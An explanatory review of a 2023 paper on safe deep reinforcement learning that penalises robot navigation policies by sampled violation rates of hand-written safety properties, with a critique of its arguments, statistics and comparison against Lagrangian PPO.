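# Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties: the 2023 paper by Marchesini, Marzari, Farinelli and Amato

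## What problem does the paper try to solve?

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* is a 2023 paper by Enrico Marchesini, Luca Marzari, Alessandro Farinelli and Christopher Amato about training robots and other agents to avoid unsafe behaviour. The usual way to make such training safer is to penalize the agent each time it does something unsafe, such as driving into a wall. The authors instead estimate, during training, how often the agent's neural network would choose a forbidden action across the whole region around a dangerous situation, and they subtract that share from the reward. If the network would drive forward in 80% of the situations where a wall is close in front, the agent loses 0.8 points, even though it has never been in most of those situations.

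The authors presented the paper in London at AAMAS 2023, a conference on autonomous agents. Marchesini and Amato were then at Northeastern University, and Marzari and Farinelli were at the University of Verona. Marchesini and Marzari contributed equally. Marzari completed a doctorate at Verona in March 2026 and started a postdoctoral post at TU Wien the next month. Marzari works mainly on verifying neural networks, which means proving things about what a network will do, and the 2023 paper is easiest to understand as applying an idea from verification to training.

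### Rewards, costs and a price on cost

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step an agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. For the wheeled robot in the paper, the state consists of 11 laser distance readings plus the distance and direction of a target, and the actions are movements such as driving forward or turning left. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written π. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity, the expected discounted return, as large as possible:

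$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots \bigr]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step of a run, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The 𝔼 is an average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

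This formula accounts for safety only if the reward does. If cutting a corner past an obstacle yields more reward than going around it, the trained robot cuts the corner. A designer can subtract points for collisions but has to guess how many. If the penalty is too small, the robot still drives into things, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still.

Constrained reinforcement learning swaps the guess for a limit. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed making it the standard formalism for research on safe exploration. The designer defines a separate cost signal C, positive when the agent does something unsafe and zero otherwise, and chooses a threshold d. The expected accumulated cost is the same discounted sum as before with C in place of r, and the task becomes:

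$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

In words: among all policies whose expected cost stays at or below d, find the one with the highest return.

Most training algorithms maximise a single number and have no place to put a constraint. A Lagrangian method gets round this by giving cost a price, λ, and maximising the return minus λ times the excess cost. Lagrangian PPO, or LPPO, does this on top of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training policies. It is the constrained method against which Marchesini and colleagues compare their own. They cite for it *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), where the traditional rule for updating the price is:

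$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

K is a step size. Suppose the cost threshold is 20, the multiplier on cost starts at 0.5 and K is 0.01 (invented numbers). The agent runs its current policy and accumulates a cost of 35, which is 15 over the threshold, so the multiplier rises by 0.15 to 0.65. The next policy update then gives more weight to avoiding cost. If the new policy's cost is 24, the multiplier rises again, to 0.69. If the following policy's cost is 12, the multiplier drops to 0.61, and the next update gives slightly more weight to reward relative to cost.

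The Lagrange multiplier always lags behind the agent's behaviour, which can make costs overshoot the limit or swing around it. Stooke and colleagues saw this in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. A larger K damped the swings but eventually reduced the return. Their remedy was to make the multiplier also respond to how far cost currently exceeds the limit and how fast cost is growing.

### The complaint about yes-or-no costs

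Stooke and colleagues also train an estimator that predicts future cost from a given state, alongside the usual one that predicts future reward. Marchesini and colleagues object that the cost estimator has very little to learn from.

Suppose a robot drives forward into a wall when its front laser reading is 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its target is to the left. The environment returns a positive cost for driving forward in that exact state. This cost doesn't tell the agent whether it is safe to drive forward at a reading of 0.04, or with the target to the right, although anyone who knows the robot's size and speed could tell that these actions end in the same collision. To learn this from the cost signal, the agent has to crash in those states too. Marchesini and colleagues regard this as self-defeating, since the cost was meant to limit the number of crashes.

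I think the argument is basically right but easy to overstate. A neural network generalizes across similar states, so raising its cost estimate at a reading of 0.03 will usually raise the estimate at 0.04 as well. Training also passes the cost back to the states that led up to the collision. The agent therefore doesn't need to hit the wall at every possible reading. How many collisions it does need is an empirical question, which the paper addresses only indirectly, by comparing PPO trained with the plain cost subtracted from the reward to PPO trained with the estimated violation rate subtracted instead. That comparison tests which signal trains better policies, but not whether sparse costs are the reason.

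Marchesini and colleagues also claim that learned value functions give poor estimates and leave training stuck in local optima. They don't test this themselves but cite Ilyas and colleagues (2020) and Marchesini and Amato (2023), who study value estimates in deep policy-gradient methods generally, rather than estimates of cost. The claim would also apply to the new method, which removes the extra estimator for cost but still uses PPO's learned predictor of future reward. Once the reward includes a penalty, that predictor has to account for the penalty too.

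### Rules that cover a region

The alternative is to write down what the engineer already knows as a safety property. A safety property combines a precondition, which defines a region of states, with a postcondition, which specifies what the policy must not do there. One of the paper's properties is "There is an obstacle close in front, so do not go forward". Its precondition covers all states where the front laser reading is between 0 and 0.05, whatever the other ten readings and the position of the target. Its postcondition rules out action 4, the forward movement. The 0.05 limit is the smallest scaled distance, found by measurement, at which the robot can still turn away from an obstacle in front when moving at full speed.

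If a policy scores every action and takes the highest-scoring one, the postcondition holds in a state when at least one other action scores higher than the forbidden one. (The inequality printed in the 2023 paper requires every other action to score higher, but the authors' explanation and algorithm use the weaker condition.) The violation rate is the share of the region in which the policy picks the forbidden action.

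A property of this kind applies to one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that such step-wise checks cannot show what happens over a whole run. For example, a robot that never drives forward into a close obstacle may still hit one while turning.

### From a verdict to a rate

Driving the robot around tests only the states it happens to encounter. Formal verification analyses the network mathematically over the entire region, and either proves that the property holds everywhere or finds a state where it fails.

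Verifying a policy network is hard because there can be so many cases to check. Many policy networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once you fix which units pass their input and which output zero, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. The robot policies in a companion paper, *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), have 128 of these units, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ patterns. Good verifiers skip most of them, but Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, and none exists unless P = NP.

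A second problem is that a rule as broad as "obstacle close in front" covers so many states that almost any trained policy will break it somewhere. The verifier then returns the same result for a policy that fails in a tiny fraction of those states as for one that fails in nearly all of them.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli addressed this in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2021 paper that introduced the tool ProVe. It works like this:

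1. ProVe treats each input as an interval and pushes the intervals through the network layer by layer. The result is a range of possible scores for every action.
2. It compares the ranges. If the highest possible score for "forward" is below the lowest possible score for "turn left", the policy never goes forward anywhere in this piece of the region, and ProVe marks the piece as safe. If the lowest score for "forward" is above the highest score of every other action, the whole piece violates the property.
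3. If the ranges overlap, ProVe cannot tell. It cuts the piece in two and starts again on each half.

Cutting helps because interval arithmetic overestimates the output range less on smaller pieces. In a toy network from the paper, a single cut narrows the computed range from [6, 56] to [8, 54]. To make sure the process ends, the user sets a minimum interval size, which for the robot was the precision of its laser sensor. ProVe then calculates the violation rate by dividing the total size of the violating pieces by the size of the whole region. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) judged this more informative than the usual verdict. They also noted that ProVe requires access to the network's internals but no model of the environment.

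Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate tracks actual safety, using networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, all of which earned the maximum reward. They wrote two properties, both of the form "intruder close on the left, never turn left". The estimated collision rate on a set of safety-critical situations fell steadily with the violation rate, from 14.21% for a network with a violation rate of about 50% to 0.72% for one with a violation rate of about 5%. This is good evidence that the violation rate provides information that the reward lacks, though it comes from six networks that Corsi and colleagues chose for their spread of violation rates.

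They also call the violation rate an upper bound on the real probability of failure, which does not follow. The rate weights every state in the region equally. If 5% of the states are violations, a robot that spends most of its time in those states would fail far more than 5% of the time. A year earlier, the same three authors, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, had warned in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) that some states in a region are more likely to occur than others and that the rate ignores this.

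### What was new in 2023

ProVe was fast for a formal verification tool, but too slow to use during training, which would require repeated checks as the policy changes. It took 1,163 seconds to check 15 standard aircraft properties, compared with 25,527 for the established verifier Neurify. ProVe's developers used it to evaluate policies and left safety-oriented training for future work.

Marchesini and colleagues write in 2023 that the formal violation "has not been previously investigated to foster safety in DRL [deep reinforcement learning]". This may be literally true of rates computed by formal proof, but it leaves a misleading impression, because Marchesini and Farinelli, with Corsi, had already used an estimated violation rate during training in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method periodically makes slightly mutated copies of the current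 policy and keeps those that earn at least as much reward at no higher cost. It then continues training with whichever policy, among these copies and the original, has the lowest estimated violation rate. The estimate used 60 sampled states, came within 0.5% of the formally computed value and ran more than 73.8 times faster than the formal verifier Neurify. On one task, training took a couple of hours, compared with the more than 48 it would have taken with formal verification.

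Sampling was not new in the 2023 paper, although the paper lists it first among its contributions. The idea goes back at least to the 2020 paper, which used it to evaluate trained policies, and the companion paper by Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli credits the sample-based estimate to the 2022 and 2023 papers together. The 2020 and 2022 versions use the samples to find the lowest and highest score each action reaches, then compare those ranges much as ProVe does. The 2023 version instead checks which action the policy picks in each sampled state and counts the forbidden ones. Unlike the 2022 method, it also generates extra safety properties automatically when the agent meets an unsafe state during training.

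The bigger change is that the 2023 method subtracts the violation rate from the reward, so ordinary training tends to lower that rate. In the 2022 method, a high rate mattered only when one of the mutated copies happened to be safer.

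## How are unsafe decisions counted and turned into a penalty?

Marchesini and colleagues estimate the violation rate from random samples because an exact count would take too long. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that counting every violation is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of a logical formula. Counting those solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has one.

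The procedure needs the network, the robot's current state, the list of safety properties and a sample size m:

1. Find the properties whose region contains the current state. If the front laser reads 0.03, "do not go forward" applies.
2. Draw m random states from the region of each property that applies.
3. Run all these states through the network in one batch.
4. Count the states in which the forbidden action gets the highest score.
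5. Divide by the number of sampled states, which is m times the number of properties that apply.

The current state affects the penalty only by determining which properties apply. The samples come from each property's whole region, so a robot with a front reading of 0.01 gets the same penalty, apart from sampling noise, as one with a reading of 0.049. The division in the last step can also lower the penalty in corners. If the network would go forward in 90% of the region for front obstacles and turn left in 10% of the region for left obstacles, a robot with a wall only in front gets a penalty of 0.9. A robot with walls in front and on the left gets the average, 0.5, although it has fewer ways out.

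### The region and the count

Written out in full, "do not go forward" is:

$$x_5 \in [0,\,0.05],\quad x_0,\dots,x_4,\,x_6,\dots,x_{10} \in [0,1],\quad x_{11},x_{12} \in [-1,1] \;\Longrightarrow\; a \neq 4$$

The inputs x₀ to x₁₀ are the laser readings, with x₅ pointing straight ahead, and the last two inputs are the distance and direction of the target. Only the front reading has a narrow interval. Its upper end is a measured constant that depends on how much room the robot needs to turn away at full speed, so a faster robot would need a larger value. This constant is the only part of the property that relies on the engineer's knowledge of the robot.

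To count violations, Marchesini and colleagues add a layer to the network that subtracts the forbidden action's score from every action's score. In their example, a network scores three actions 3, 1 and 2, and the first is forbidden. The differences are 0, −2 and −1. The largest is 0, so no other action scores higher than the forbidden one, and the state counts as a violation.

If the scores are instead 2, 1 and 3, the differences are 0, −1 and 1. The largest difference belongs to the third action, so the policy picks that action and the algorithm counts no violation. The inequality printed in the paper requires the forbidden action to score lowest, so under it this state would be a violation even though the robot would not take the forbidden action. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues write the forward property with the weaker condition that the algorithm uses.

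The count also assumes that the policy always takes its highest-scoring action. During training, however, PPO picks actions at random using the network's probabilities. If those are 34% for forward, 36% for left and 30% for right, the state counts as safe because left scores highest, but the robot would still drive forward about a third of the time.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Marchesini and colleagues took ten networks from random points in training and compared their estimates with the rates computed by ProVe:

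| Method | Forward | Left | Right | Mean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 81.48% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.53% | 157 s |
| 100 samples | 81.0% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 76.00% | 0.053 s |
| 1,000 samples | 81.1% | 73.63% | 73.67% | 76.13% | 0.056 s |
| 10,000 samples | 81.17% | 73.65% | 73.68% | 76.17% | 0.060 s |

The method is usable because sampling is much faster than ProVe. An episode lasts up to 500 steps. If the robot spent 50 of them close to obstacles, computing the penalties for that episode would take more than two hours with ProVe and about three seconds with sampling.

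The paper gives the error as 0.69% with 100 samples and 0.47% with 10,000. These are relative errors of averages. The estimate of 76.00% is 0.53 percentage points below ProVe's 76.53%, and 0.53 is 0.69% of 76.53. Averaging over ten networks and three properties also lets overestimates and underestimates cancel. For one network and one property with a true violation rate p, the typical sampling error is:

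$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{m}}$$

With p = 0.765, that comes to about 4.2 percentage points for 100 samples and 0.42 for 10,000.

An error of four points does little harm in training. The robot loses 0.80 instead of 0.76 on one step, and such errors average out over thousands of steps. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples also adds only 7 milliseconds, and Marzari and colleagues used 10,000 in the companion paper.

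Counting also avoids a bias in the older estimates, which compared the ranges of scores found by sampling. The lowest and highest scores in a sample always lie inside the true range, so the estimated range comes out too narrow. In a 2020 test, Corsi and colleagues got a width of 0.0063 from 20 samples when the true width was about 0.0091.

All nine estimates in the table are lower than ProVe's figures, and with 10,000 samples the gap is too large to be sampling noise. Averaging over 30 combinations of network and property should bring the typical sampling error below 0.1 points, but the means differ by 0.36 points. The difference may arise because ProVe stops dividing the region at a minimum interval size, so its rate is not exact either.

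The ProVe rates for forward, left and right are harder to explain because they add up to about 230%. A policy picks one action per state, so the rates could add up to at most 100% if a network's choices hardly depended on which laser reading was short. If these rates count only states where the network selects the forbidden action, the networks mostly steered towards obstacles, driving forward when the front was blocked, turning left when the left was blocked and turning right when the right was blocked.

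The total would be much less surprising under the stricter printed condition. Only one action per state can have the lowest score (barring ties), so at least two of the three movements would always fail the condition, and a network that ignored the short reading would get a total between 200% and 300%. The comparison may therefore have used the printed condition rather than the one in the algorithm, though this is an inference from arithmetic that Marchesini and colleagues do not discuss. Sampling would still be a good substitute for ProVe as long as both used the same condition, but a rate of 76% would then be a poor measure of how often the robots would have driven into something.

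Sampling does worst on rare violations. If 0.1% of a region is unsafe, the chance that 100 samples all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, use a general form of this calculation. If n sampled states all turn out safe, then at least a share R of the region is safe with confidence α, where:

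$$\alpha = 1 - R^n$$

If 100 samples contain no unsafe decisions, we can be 95% confident that at least about 97% of the region is safe. Reaching the same confidence for 99.9% of the region takes roughly 3,000 such samples. The 2023 method doesn't provide a confidence statement of this kind, but *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee to the estimate.

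Missing a 0.1% violation lowers the penalty by only 0.001. The same miss is a serious problem when certifying the finished robot, so Marchesini and colleagues go back to ProVe for that step.

### Why a penalty and not a constraint?

The estimated rate enters the training objective like this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) - Z_{\pi}(s_t \pm \epsilon)\Bigr]$$

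Here Z is the violation rate of the current policy π in the region around the state sₜ, and ε is the size of that region. Replacing Z with the plain cost signal gives the formula for training with a cost penalty. As printed, the formula discounts future rewards but not future penalties. A program that subtracts the penalty from the reward before passing the result to PPO would discount both.

In the navigation tasks, the robot earns 1 point for reaching the target. On every other step, its reward is its progress towards the target minus a small constant. A single step with a violation rate of 0.8 therefore cancels most of the reward for reaching the target. The designer no longer has to decide how bad each situation is, but still has to decide how much a violation rate of 1 should count against the 1 point for reaching the target. The authors tried an adjustable weight on the penalty in an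 appendix.

Marchesini et al. also compare the violation rate's role to a Lagrange multiplier's. The resemblance is loose, because the multiplier in LPPO keeps growing while cost stays above the threshold, whereas the violation penalty never exceeds 1 and enforces no threshold.

Their main theoretical argument for a penalty is that it can leave the optimal policy of the original task unchanged, because it doesn't rule out any policies or constrain exploration. They cite a 1999 paper on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell. The guarantee in that paper covers extra rewards where each state has a fixed value and the agent collects the (discounted) change in value as it moves. The agent gets back whatever it lost by entering a bad state when it leaves, so these rewards don't favor one policy over another. The agent never gets a violation penalty back, so the guarantee does not apply.

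Marchesini et al. concede in a footnote that the optimal policy does change in navigation, the subject of the paper's main experiments, because safe policies avoid obstacles. In some of the tasks the simulated robot can pass straight through obstacles, and the shortest route to the target may do so. A penalty that left this route optimal would have failed to serve its purpose. The remaining argument for a penalty is that it discourages unsafe behaviour without forbidding it. This may help the robot explore, but it also means that enough reward can outweigh any amount of danger.

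Marchesini and colleagues also argue that a penalty is practical because it removes the need for a separate cost estimator, which works poorly for a quantity that depends on the current policy. They follow *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2019) in noting that constrained methods do not work with value-based algorithms, which learn a score for each action instead of learning a policy directly. A penalty can be used with these algorithms, so they could add it to DuelDDQN, which is value-based, as well as to PPO.

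But the penalty still depends on the current policy, so the penalty for the same state changes whenever the network changes, and PPO's predictor of future reward has to adjust. PPO at least trains on fresh data, whereas value-based methods like DuelDDQN normally reuse old experience. Unless the program recomputes the stored penalties, they were computed from an earlier version of the network.

### Which action gets the blame?

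A penalty should make the agent less likely to repeat the action that caused it. Whether the violation penalty does this depends on when the agent receives it, and the paper is unclear about that. The algorithm computes a rate whenever the current state lies in a property's region. But Marchesini and colleagues also write that each collision returns a cost signal that can be used to compute the penalty, and in the companion paper Marzari and colleagues compute the penalty only after an unsafe event. The analysis below goes beyond both papers.

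Suppose the robot is penalized in every state inside the region. A wall is close in front, and the network would drive forward in 80% of such states. The penalty is 0.8 whether the robot drives forward or turns left, because it depends on what the network would do across the region, not on what the robot just did. PPO judges an action by comparing its outcome with the average outcome from the same state, so a penalty that is the same for every action cancels out.

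The actions can still lead to different total penalties. A robot that turns may get the wall out of its front beam after one step and receive a total penalty of 0.8, while a robot that drives on through the obstacle for five steps receives 4. Training can therefore teach the robot to leave the region quickly or stay out of it, but a fixed penalty for being near a wall could do the same. To reduce the violation rate directly, the algorithm would have to calculate how the rate changes with the network's weights, which standard PPO doesn't do because it treats the reward as a given number.

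Now suppose the robot is penalized only after a collision. Driving forward has a penalty of 0.8 and turning away has none, so the penalty does single out the bad action. But the robot has to crash to receive it, as with a plain cost, so the criticism of sparse costs also applies to the new method. The main remaining difference is that the penalty shrinks as the policy improves across the region.

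Neither version uses the penalty to directly correct thousands of decisions the robot has never made. The method may still work better than a cost penalty, but the reason would be less obvious than the one the authors give.

### Unlikely states and whole journeys

The violation rate gives every state in the region equal weight, so it mostly measures the network's behaviour in scenes that a robot would rarely or never meet. When a robot faces a flat wall, the beams on either side of the front beam also hit the wall. With beams 18 degrees apart and a front reading of 0.05, both neighbours would read about 0.053. The sampling procedure draws each reading independently, so both neighbours fall below 0.1 in only 1% of samples. In most of the others, the obstacle in front is something like a thin pole, with unrelated objects at random distances around it.

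This can make a policy look worse than it is. Corsi and colleagues plotted the states an agent visited over 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, and found that the violations were among states it rarely reached. A policy can also look better than it is if the few realistic scenes are the ones the network gets wrong.

A narrower region can be more realistic. For a robot with five laser beams, the companion paper gives an example of a forward property in which the front reading is at most 0.05, the readings on either side of it are between 0.03 and 0.08, and the two outer readings are at least 0.95. This looks much more like a real obstacle with free space on both sides. But it covers only about 0.00003% of the possible laser readings, while the property with a single narrow interval covers 5%, so an engineer who wants realistic regions has to write many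 more of them.

Even with perfect sampling, the rate would miss problems that arise only over a sequence of decisions, because it is calculated from each decision separately. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) shows a simulated robot that alternates forever between turning right and turning left. Each turn is harmless, and no rule against driving into obstacles would flag it, but the robot never reaches its target.

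The same gap exists for collisions. In their 2026 survey Marzari and colleagues define safety over a whole trajectory as the requirement that no run from any permitted starting state ever reaches an unsafe state:

$$\forall s_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\;\; \forall t \ge 0:\;\; s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

They point out that a policy partly determines which states it will face next, so small errors can build up and take the robot somewhere no single decision would have. Even if each decision near obstacles has only an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a robot that makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. Real decisions are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and we can't tell which from the violation rate. Moving obstacles make things worse, because whether standing still is safe can depend on where the obstacle is heading, and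 a single set of laser readings contains distances but no speeds.

Checking whole trajectories requires knowing how the environment responds to the robot's actions. Mazouni and colleagues' review describes one approach, which is to run the policy many times in a formal model of the task and estimate how often a run breaks the rule. Another is to compute every state the robot could reach at each step. This can give a proof, but the calculation has to overestimate the set of reachable states, and the overestimate grows with each step. Marchesini and colleagues use model-free training, in which the agent learns without a model of its environment, so either check would take extra work. Their method needs only the network and a list of regions. This makes it fast enough to use during training, but it also means that a violation rate of zero would not prove that the robot never crashes.

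## Were the trained robots safer than those trained with constraints?

Testing whether the penalty makes robots safer therefore requires counting collisions, which Marchesini and colleagues did in simulation. In an arena new to all the robots, those trained with the violation penalty collided about as often as those trained with LPPO, the constrained method, but reached three times as many targets.

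### The arenas

The robot is a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled research robot, simulated in the game engine Unity. Its task is mapless navigation: it has to drive to a random target without a map, guided only by its lasers and the target's relative position. It picks from a short list of movements, each with its own driving and turning speed, because this makes training faster than choosing speeds freely. In symbols, the reward at each step is:

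$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot reaches the target} \\ (d_{t-1} - d_t) - \beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here d is the distance to the target and β is the small constant, which favours short routes. The progress terms add up to the same total on every route, because a robot that drives away from the target has to make up the distance later. A detour around an obstacle therefore reduces the total reward by only β per extra step, plus the effect of discounting for a later arrival. With β = 0.01 (an invented value), a 20-step detour loses 0.2 points before discounting. The robot therefore has a small but constant incentive to cut through obstacles if it can.

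The robot trains in four arenas, each 4 m by 4 m. Two contain fixed, box-shaped obstacles, and two contain cylinders that move towards random positions at constant speed. In one arena of each pair, a collision ends the episode. In the other, the lasers detect the obstacles but the robot can drive through them, and the only consequence is a cost signal.

Obstacles that the robot can pass through are a harder test of safety. When a collision ends the episode, the robot loses any remaining reward, so even an agent trained on reward alone has a reason to avoid obstacles. With passable obstacles, an agent that ignores the cost signal collects the full reward by taking the shortest route, and it can collide many times in one episode. Moving obstacles add a different difficulty because one can drift onto the target, and then the robot has to stand still and wait, even though it loses β in reward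 at each step.

### What the robots learned

Marchesini and colleagues ran four training methods ten times each in the passable arenas: plain PPO with no safety information, PPO with the cost penalty, PPO with the violation penalty, and LPPO. They also tried the two penalties with DuelDDQN, but dropped it after it did worse than PPO in the arenas where collisions end the episode. They put the results from those arenas in an appendix and report in the main text only that the violation penalty matched or beat the other methods on targets reached.

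LPPO needs a cost threshold, which Marchesini et al. set to the average cost of the agent trained with the cost penalty. That agent's policy therefore satisfies LPPO's constraint, at least on average, so a perfect constrained optimiser would earn at least as much reward. If LPPO earns less, the cause is its training, which failed to find a better policy that the constraint allows.

LPPO stayed within the threshold most of the time but reached the fewest targets, and it never learned to navigate effectively with moving obstacles. Plain PPO reached the most targets at the highest cost. The two penalties performed more similarly, but the violation penalty matched or beat the cost penalty on both targets and cost. By the end of training, its violation rate was also lower by about 2.2% in one arena and 4.6% in the other. Marchesini and colleagues calculate that these differences amount to 1,320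 and 2,760 fewer unsafe decisions.

Both conversions imply 60,000 decisions, most of which the robots probably never faced. In the companion paper, Marzari and colleagues make the same kind of conversion by multiplying the difference by the number of sampled states. If the 2023 paper does this too, the 2,760 are hypothetical situations in which the network would have picked a forbidden action, not crashes that the method prevented.

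### The formal check

After training, the authors used ProVe to compute violation rates for the policies from the passable arenas:

| Obstacles | Training method | Forward | Left | Right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | PPO | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 1.24 |
| Fixed | Cost penalty | 0.27 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.44 ± 0.33 | 1.21 |
| Fixed | Violation penalty | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.14 | 1.11 |
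| Fixed | LPPO | 0.19 ± 0.0 | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 0.55 ± 0.12 | 1.21 |
| Moving | PPO | 0.24 ± 0.0 | 0.36 ± 0.0 | 0.40 ± 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Moving | Cost penalty | 0.32 ± 0.23 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Moving | Violation penalty | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Moving | LPPO | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.16 | 0.37 |

Marchesini and colleagues call the violation penalty the safest method overall because it has the lowest sum of violation rates in both arenas, but its lead is small. LPPO's three rates with fixed obstacles add up to 1.17, not the printed 1.21, so the gap there is 0.06 if the individual rates are right. Robots trained with LPPO also break the forward rule less often in both arenas. That is arguably the most important rule, since driving forward is the most likely way to hit an obstacle in front.

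The spreads are also wide. The violation penalty leads the cost penalty and LPPO by between 0.06 and 0.13. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs and the three rates vary independently, these leads have standard errors between about 0.08 and 0.14, and none reaches two standard errors. The test also favours the violation penalty, because it measures compliance with rules that only this method used in training.

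The table gives no unit for its rates, so 0.42 could mean 42% of the region or only 0.42%, which would make the robots look much safer. It is probably 42%. Averaged over the three rules, the violation penalty's lead over the cost penalty is 0.033 with fixed obstacles and 0.043 with moving ones. If the rates are fractions, these leads are 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points, close to the 2.2 and 4.6 from training, whereas if they are percentages, the leads are about a hundred times too small to match.

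Plain PPO's rates with moving obstacles also make sense as fractions. They add up to exactly 1.00, the total for a robot that ignores obstacles and always picks one of the three movements. But if the rates are fractions, even the "safest" policies in the fixed arena broke the rules slightly more often than such a robot would, because the rates there add up to more than 1 for all four methods.

### The unseen arena

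The best evidence for the method comes from a fifth arena, which measures 6 m by 6 m and mixes fixed and moving passable obstacles of different shapes. Marchesini and colleagues took the best model from each training run and tested it there without further training. The last column below divides cost by targets reached and does not appear in the paper:

| Training method | Targets reached | Cost | Violation | Cost per target |
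|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 11.3 | 5.2 |
| Cost penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 29.2 ± 9.5 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 18.8 ± 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LPPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 19.5 ± 0.9 | 7.3 |

Robots trained with the violation penalty reached 20% more targets and incurred 30% less cost than those trained with the cost penalty. This result is more convincing than the formal check because the cost penalty was supposed to reduce cost. Compared with robots trained with plain PPO, those trained with the violation penalty reached about a quarter fewer targets and incurred about two thirds less cost.

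The violation penalty improves on LPPO almost entirely in completing the task. Their costs, 17.9 and 18.2, are indistinguishable given the spreads, so the two methods are equally safe for someone who runs a robot for a fixed time. For someone who needs a fixed number of deliveries, the violation penalty is about three times safer, because LPPO incurs 7.3 units of cost per target. That is worse than plain PPO, which has no safety training. LPPO evidently produced a robot that navigates badly rather than a cautious one that takes the long way round, and some of its cost may come from moving obstacles running into it.

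The result did not hold in the companion paper's unseen arena, where robots trained with a violation penalty based only on hand-written rules had a cost of 84.9, compared with 2.1 for LPPO.

### Was LPPO a fair opponent?

LPPO was the only constrained method in the comparison, and other experiments suggest that it can do much better. In *Evaluation of Safety Constraints in Autonomous Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which used static obstacles, LPPO completed 94.5% of the tasks, compared with 96.25% for PPO. LPPO collided slightly less often (3.5% against 3.75%) and stayed a little farther from obstacles.

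LPPO did better in a later paper than it had in the 2023 one. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, describe the experiment in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. They trained a simulated Turtlebot3 in Unity with PPO, PPO with a penalty of 0.01 for collisions, and LPPO with a threshold of zero. All three methods learned to reach their targets, and LPPO had the best trade-off between safety and performance over 15 runs. The set-up differed from the 2023 paper's in several ways, any of which could explain the better result. The obstacles were static, the robot had 15 distance readings and chose its speeds freely, and the LPPO code came from a public library. The experiment did not include the violation penalty, so it doesn't show whether that method or LPPO would have done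 better.

In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, by Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), Lagrangian PPO also met its limit in navigation by the end of training, though it exceeded the limit in 46% of the training steps. The paper compares Lagrangian baselines with its own method, which restarts the robot near situations where it previously broke a rule, over 50 runs per method.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the results of Lagrangian methods depend crucially on how the multiplier is set. Marchesini and colleagues give LPPO's settings in an appendix and report no search for better ones in the main text. Their experiments show that the violation penalty beat one version of LPPO, which is a much narrower result than beating constraints in general.

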